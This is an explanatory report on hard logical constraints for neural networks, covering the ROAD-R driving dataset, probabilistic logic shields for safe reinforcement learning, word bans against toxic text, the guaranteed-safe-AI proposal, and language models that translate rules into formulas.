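The driving videos mentioned at the start of the report come from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built to test networks against written requirements. It has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a self-driving car. A detector has to draw a box around each road user or traffic light and choose from 41 labels: 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations.

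Of the 243 rules, 214 each forbid two labels from appearing together, such as "red" and "green". Two require at least one label from a list, so that every box has an agent and every agent except a traffic light has a location. The rest mostly tie actions to agents, for example "only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross". Together the rules allow about one in 440,000 of the possible label sets.

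All six detectors that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested had violation rates over 90%, as given earlier, at every threshold they tried. Most predictions broke about two rules. A box with no labels breaks exactly two, the ones that require an agent and a location, so many of these violations may come from blank boxes rather than contradictory labels. The rate reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9, where few labels pass, which fits this explanation. But all six detectors also labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

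The researchers then tried a fuzzy-logic penalty in the loss, repair by a solver, and both together. The table shows results for RCGRU, the most accurate of the six detectors at 50% overlap. Scores are average precision out of 100, and a box counts as found if it overlaps the true box by at least the stated amount.

| Version of the detector | Score, 50% overlap | Score, 75% overlap | Obeys the rules |
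|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.78 | 15.98 | at most 8% of predictions |
| Penalty in the loss | 31.78 | 17.26 | no significant improvement |
| Repair with the fewest label changes | 30.56 | 15.97 | always |
| Repair weighted by how reliable each label is | 30.78 | 16.03 | always |
| Penalty and weighted repair | 31.81 | 17.27 | always |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the penalty, but only the repair made the predictions consistent with the rules. Repairing predictions with the fewest possible changes lowered the average precision of all six detectors at both overlap levels. Repair can't lower exact match, but it can lower average precision, which scores each label separately. The researchers reported the best of nine thresholds for each repair method, which probably overstates the repaired versions' scores a little. Even the best version that obeyed every rule scored only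 about 32 out of 100.

CCN+ can guarantee in one layer that predictions satisfy all 243 rules, including the 214 that contain only negated labels, and the network can train through that layer. Giunchiglia and colleagues report that CCN+ outperformed plain networks and the best earlier methods on 19 datasets, one of them for autonomous driving. Its results were much weaker on the artificial tasks in the section on accuracy.

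### Coherent labels and safe driving

Some of the rules sound like traffic law, but each one applies to the labels of a single box.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A red traffic light cannot be green | one light with both labels | reading a red light as green |
| An agent cannot turn left and signal red | one object labelled as a red light and as turning left | a car turning left at a red light |
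| Only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross | a bus labelled "waiting to cross" | overlooking a person who is waiting to cross |
| A cyclist cannot brake | a box labelled both "cyclist" and "brake" | overlooking that the cyclist ahead is slowing down |

The last rule is false of real cyclists. It holds in the dataset, probably because the definition of the "brake" label mentions lit brake lights, which bicycles seldom have. The rule makes the labels agree with the annotators' conventions, but a detector that correctly detected a cyclist braking would have to drop one of the two labels.

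None of the 41 labels describes what the self-driving car itself does, so no formula over them can require it to stop or give way. The 243 rules only require the labels to be consistent with each other.

If a detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so there is nothing to check against the rules. The rule requiring at least one agent applies to each box, not each image, so it doesn't catch the miss. A box with the wrong labels can also satisfy the rules. If a person is stepping into the road from the left, the labels "pedestrian, moving away, on the left pavement" are consistent with one another but wrong.

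Adding the car's own action as an output would allow a real driving rule, such as "if there is a pedestrian in the lane, brake". A constraint layer could then satisfy the rule in a dangerous way. Suppose the network gives 0.55 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "brake". Under the independence assumption, the allowed answers compare as follows:

- pedestrian and brake: 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028
- no pedestrian, brake: 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.023
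- no pedestrian, no braking: 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.428

The layer returns the most probable output that satisfies the rule, so it removes the pedestrian from the report and drives on. Removing the pedestrian and braking both satisfy the rule, but only braking is safe. A designer can prevent this by fixing the perception labels first and letting the rule change only the action. The car will then brake for every pedestrian the network reports, but still not for one it misses.

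### Weighting actions by their safety

Another approach leaves the perception uncertain and uses its probabilities to choose the action. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agent's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *shield* stops the agent from taking unsafe actions. Most earlier shields reject an action outright, which assumes that every action is either safe or unsafe and that the agent can tell which from its sensors.

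Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced this yes/no test with a probability. Their group, based mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, writes the safety rules as a probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules whose facts can have probabilities. Neural networks supply those probabilities from an image, for example 0.8 for "there is an obstacle in front". The program then computes how likely each action is to be safe, and the shield multiplies the policy by that number and rescales:

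$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\; \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\; \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

This is the semantic probabilistic layer's formula, with actions in place of assignments and each action's probability of being safe in place of the constraint's value of 0 or 1. If every action is certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the unsafe ones get probability 0, so the guarantee is hard.

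In the paper's example, a car has an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. Accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose also that turning towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.4, and that the other actions are safe.

| Action | Policy | Probability of being safe | Policy after the shield |
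|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

The shield raises the probability of a safe action from 0.59 to 0.76. It makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't always choose the safest action, which would be to brake or do nothing, so the car still accelerates about a quarter of the time.

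Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original one. Averaged over the original policy's choices, the new probability of safety is the mean of the squared safety values divided by the mean safety value, and a mean of squares is never below the square of the mean. The gain is the variance of the safety values divided by their mean, so it is zero when all the policy's actions are equally safe or when the policy always chooses the same action.

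The proof measures safety with the program's own probabilities. Suppose there is an obstacle in front, but the sensor network gives it a probability of only 0.01. The program then calculates that accelerating is 99.1% safe, and the shield raises the probability of accelerating from 0.50 to 0.52. This makes the policy slightly safer by the program's measure, but the actual chance of crashing into that obstacle rises from 45% to 47%.

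### What the shields did in three games

The researchers tested the shield in three simple games with two versions each. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid and must avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the agent must keep a car off the grass. Training rewarded the shielded policy and added a penalty, the semantic loss for the statement "the action is safe". Each agent was trained five times, for 600,000 steps each time. The sensor networks were over 99% accurate.

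The table gives the number of rule violations during training, scaled so that 1 is the top of the range for each game. The last column shows the results for the probabilistic shield.

| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield | Rejecting shield with random exceptions | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
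| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield had or tied for the fewest violations in every game except the first, where the rejecting shield had none. It also earned about as much reward as the others. The games are small, with five possible actions, and Yang and colleagues call their method a proof of concept.

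The Car Racing results show that a shield's effect on safety depends heavily on how the state is described. The sensors report where the grass is but not how fast the car is moving or how it slides. Even with perfect readings from those sensors, the rejecting shield caused more violations than no shield, 0.84 against 0.60 on one track and 0.67 against 0.55 on the other. It enforced its rule exactly, but the rule left out inertia. An agent trained with the safety penalty alone had 0.14 and 0.20 violations on the two tracks. The full method, which also shields actions, had 0.21 and 0.17, so here the shield added little to what the agent could learn from the penalty and its own experience.

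In Pacman the missing information is about the future, since a move that is safe now can lead into a corner. The researchers extended the program to look several steps ahead:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of the circuit | Seconds per evaluation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – |

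Each extra step made the agent safer, until the circuit became too slow to train with. The limits on exact computation therefore apply to better models of the world as well as to complicated constraints. A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), adds that exact rules for several future steps can also be cumbersome to write.

### Banned words and toxic text

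The methods for constraining text can guarantee that a language model never writes a word from a list. People usually want such a ban to reduce toxic text, but toxicity depends on what a text means to its reader. "People like you shouldn't be allowed near children" contains no word that would be on such a list, and a court report that quotes a threat word for word may contain several. People can also get around the ban by misspelling words.

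Researchers usually measure toxicity with a classifier, a network trained on people's ratings of texts. Banning a list of words may well lower the average toxicity score, because those words are common in toxic text. But the guarantee covers only the listed words, so any effect on toxicity has to be measured for each model and each kind of prompt.

A program could instead discard every text whose classifier score is above a limit. This would give a hard guarantee that no output scores above the limit, but toxic text that the classifier wrongly scores low would still get through. The score comes closer than the word list to measuring what people care about, but anyone can read the word list and see what it covers, which isn't possible with the score.

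### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of guarantee, called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

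| Part | Constraint layer for medicines | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|
| World model | none | sensor probabilities and crash rules for one or a few steps |
| Safety specification | A and B never together | no crash |
| Verifier | proof that the layer returns only allowed answers | calculation of the probability that each action is safe |

An output layer comes with a specification for outputs and a proof that they meet it for every input and any weights, but it does not connect those outputs to their effects. In the medicine example, the connection is direct, because a doctor who follows the recommendation gives the patient exactly what the software listed. For a car, the effects also depend on the road surface, the brakes and how other people behave. If a trustworthy model marked each action as acceptable or not, a constraint layer could enforce the result, so the two approaches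 can be combined.

Critics of the proposal argue that the world model and the specification are the hard parts. A proof can be valid even if the model behind it omits something, as the rejecting shield's rule omitted inertia. Omitting two quantities made that shield harmful in a simple racing game, and a model of city traffic would have to include many more quantities. The problem gets harder as systems become more general. There is no agreed list of variables that describes everything a general-purpose assistant might affect, let alone a formula that separates acceptable effects from unacceptable ones.

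Supporters can reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. It can include its own uncertainty, so that the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. Engineers can start in narrow fields where good models already exist. Other people can also inspect and correct a written model much more easily than a network's weights.

The shield experiments provide some support for both sides. In Pacman, a crude model of the next few moves reduced violations without predicting exactly where the ghosts would go. But a stated probability of harm is only as accurate as the model that produces it. In the example with the overlooked obstacle, the car's program gave a 95% chance of safety when the true figure was about 49%. Establishing a limit on the probability of harm therefore requires evidence about the model's own errors from real-world tests.

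How well the reply works therefore depends on the field. For dangerous pairs of medicines, the specification is a list that pharmacists can check line by line, and the world model is hardly needed. For driving, the proposal needs a model of traffic that nobody has yet shown to be accurate enough. For a general assistant, the critics have the stronger case so far, because nobody can begin a proof until someone has written down what to prove.

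### Who writes the formula?

Every method in this field assumes that someone has already turned the rule into logic. In the study of faulty formulas mentioned earlier, Bortolotti and colleagues had language models do this step. They gathered 18 tasks, including ROAD-R, Sudoku and the Warcraft maps, and described each rule in plain English. The language model received the description and the name and meaning of every variable, and it could correct syntax errors after seeing the error message. The researchers then counted the assignments that the generated formula and the human formula had in common.

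All 11 models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The best, gpt-oss-120b, reached an average F1 score of 0.79, where 1 means that both formulas allow exactly the same assignments. The worst, gemma3-27b, reached 0.04, and more than half of its formulas had syntax errors. Detailed descriptions raised the average score across models from 0.33 to 0.46. The models also did better when they wrote the rule as a Python program (0.58 for the best format) than when they listed clauses directly (0.36).

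Next, the researchers used the best format with detailed descriptions and built a semantic probabilistic layer from each formula. The formulas from gpt-oss-120b worked in all 18 tasks and matched the human formula exactly in 16. The two smaller models failed to give a usable formula in six and seven tasks, respectively. Where the formulas worked, predictions were on average about as good as those made with the human formula.

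| Task and model | Assignments allowed, relative to the human formula | Prediction F1, human formula | Change with the generated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft maps, gpt-oss-120b | 1.75 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| ROAD-R, gpt-oss-120b | 1.03 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Pattern puzzle, qwen3-8b | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-100, gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.35 | −0.08 |

In the last row, the generated formula was logically identical to the human one, and the score still fell by 0.08, so a drop of that size can come from differences in training or in the compiled circuit. The ROAD-R drop may therefore have little to do with the formula's mistakes. The pattern-puzzle formula more clearly did damage, because it excluded 98% of the correct combinations.

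In the tests, every prediction made with the overly permissive Warcraft formula still satisfied the true rule. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that the network can learn from its training data to avoid the extra assignments the formula allows, as long as new inputs resemble the training inputs. This is still an important loss for safety. The layer guarantees that outputs satisfy the formula it was given, but they now satisfy the true rule only because the network learned it, and hard guarantees are meant to avoid relying on what the network learned.

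In most of the comparisons, the language models' formulas also did better at including the correct assignments than at excluding the wrong ones. Checking each rule against the annotated data, as in ROAD-R, catches rules that are too strict. It can't catch a missing rule, because real examples never contradict a formula that allows too much. Annotation errors can also make the check remove a true rule. ROAD-R omits "it is not possible to both move towards and move away" for this reason.

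Bortolotti and colleagues want the generated formulas to support experts, not replace them, since a person can read and correct a formula. They score the generated formulas against a human-written one, which exists for a benchmark but not for a new application. A hospital that asked a language model to formalise its prescribing rules would need a pharmacist to look for dangerous drug pairs that the formula left out.
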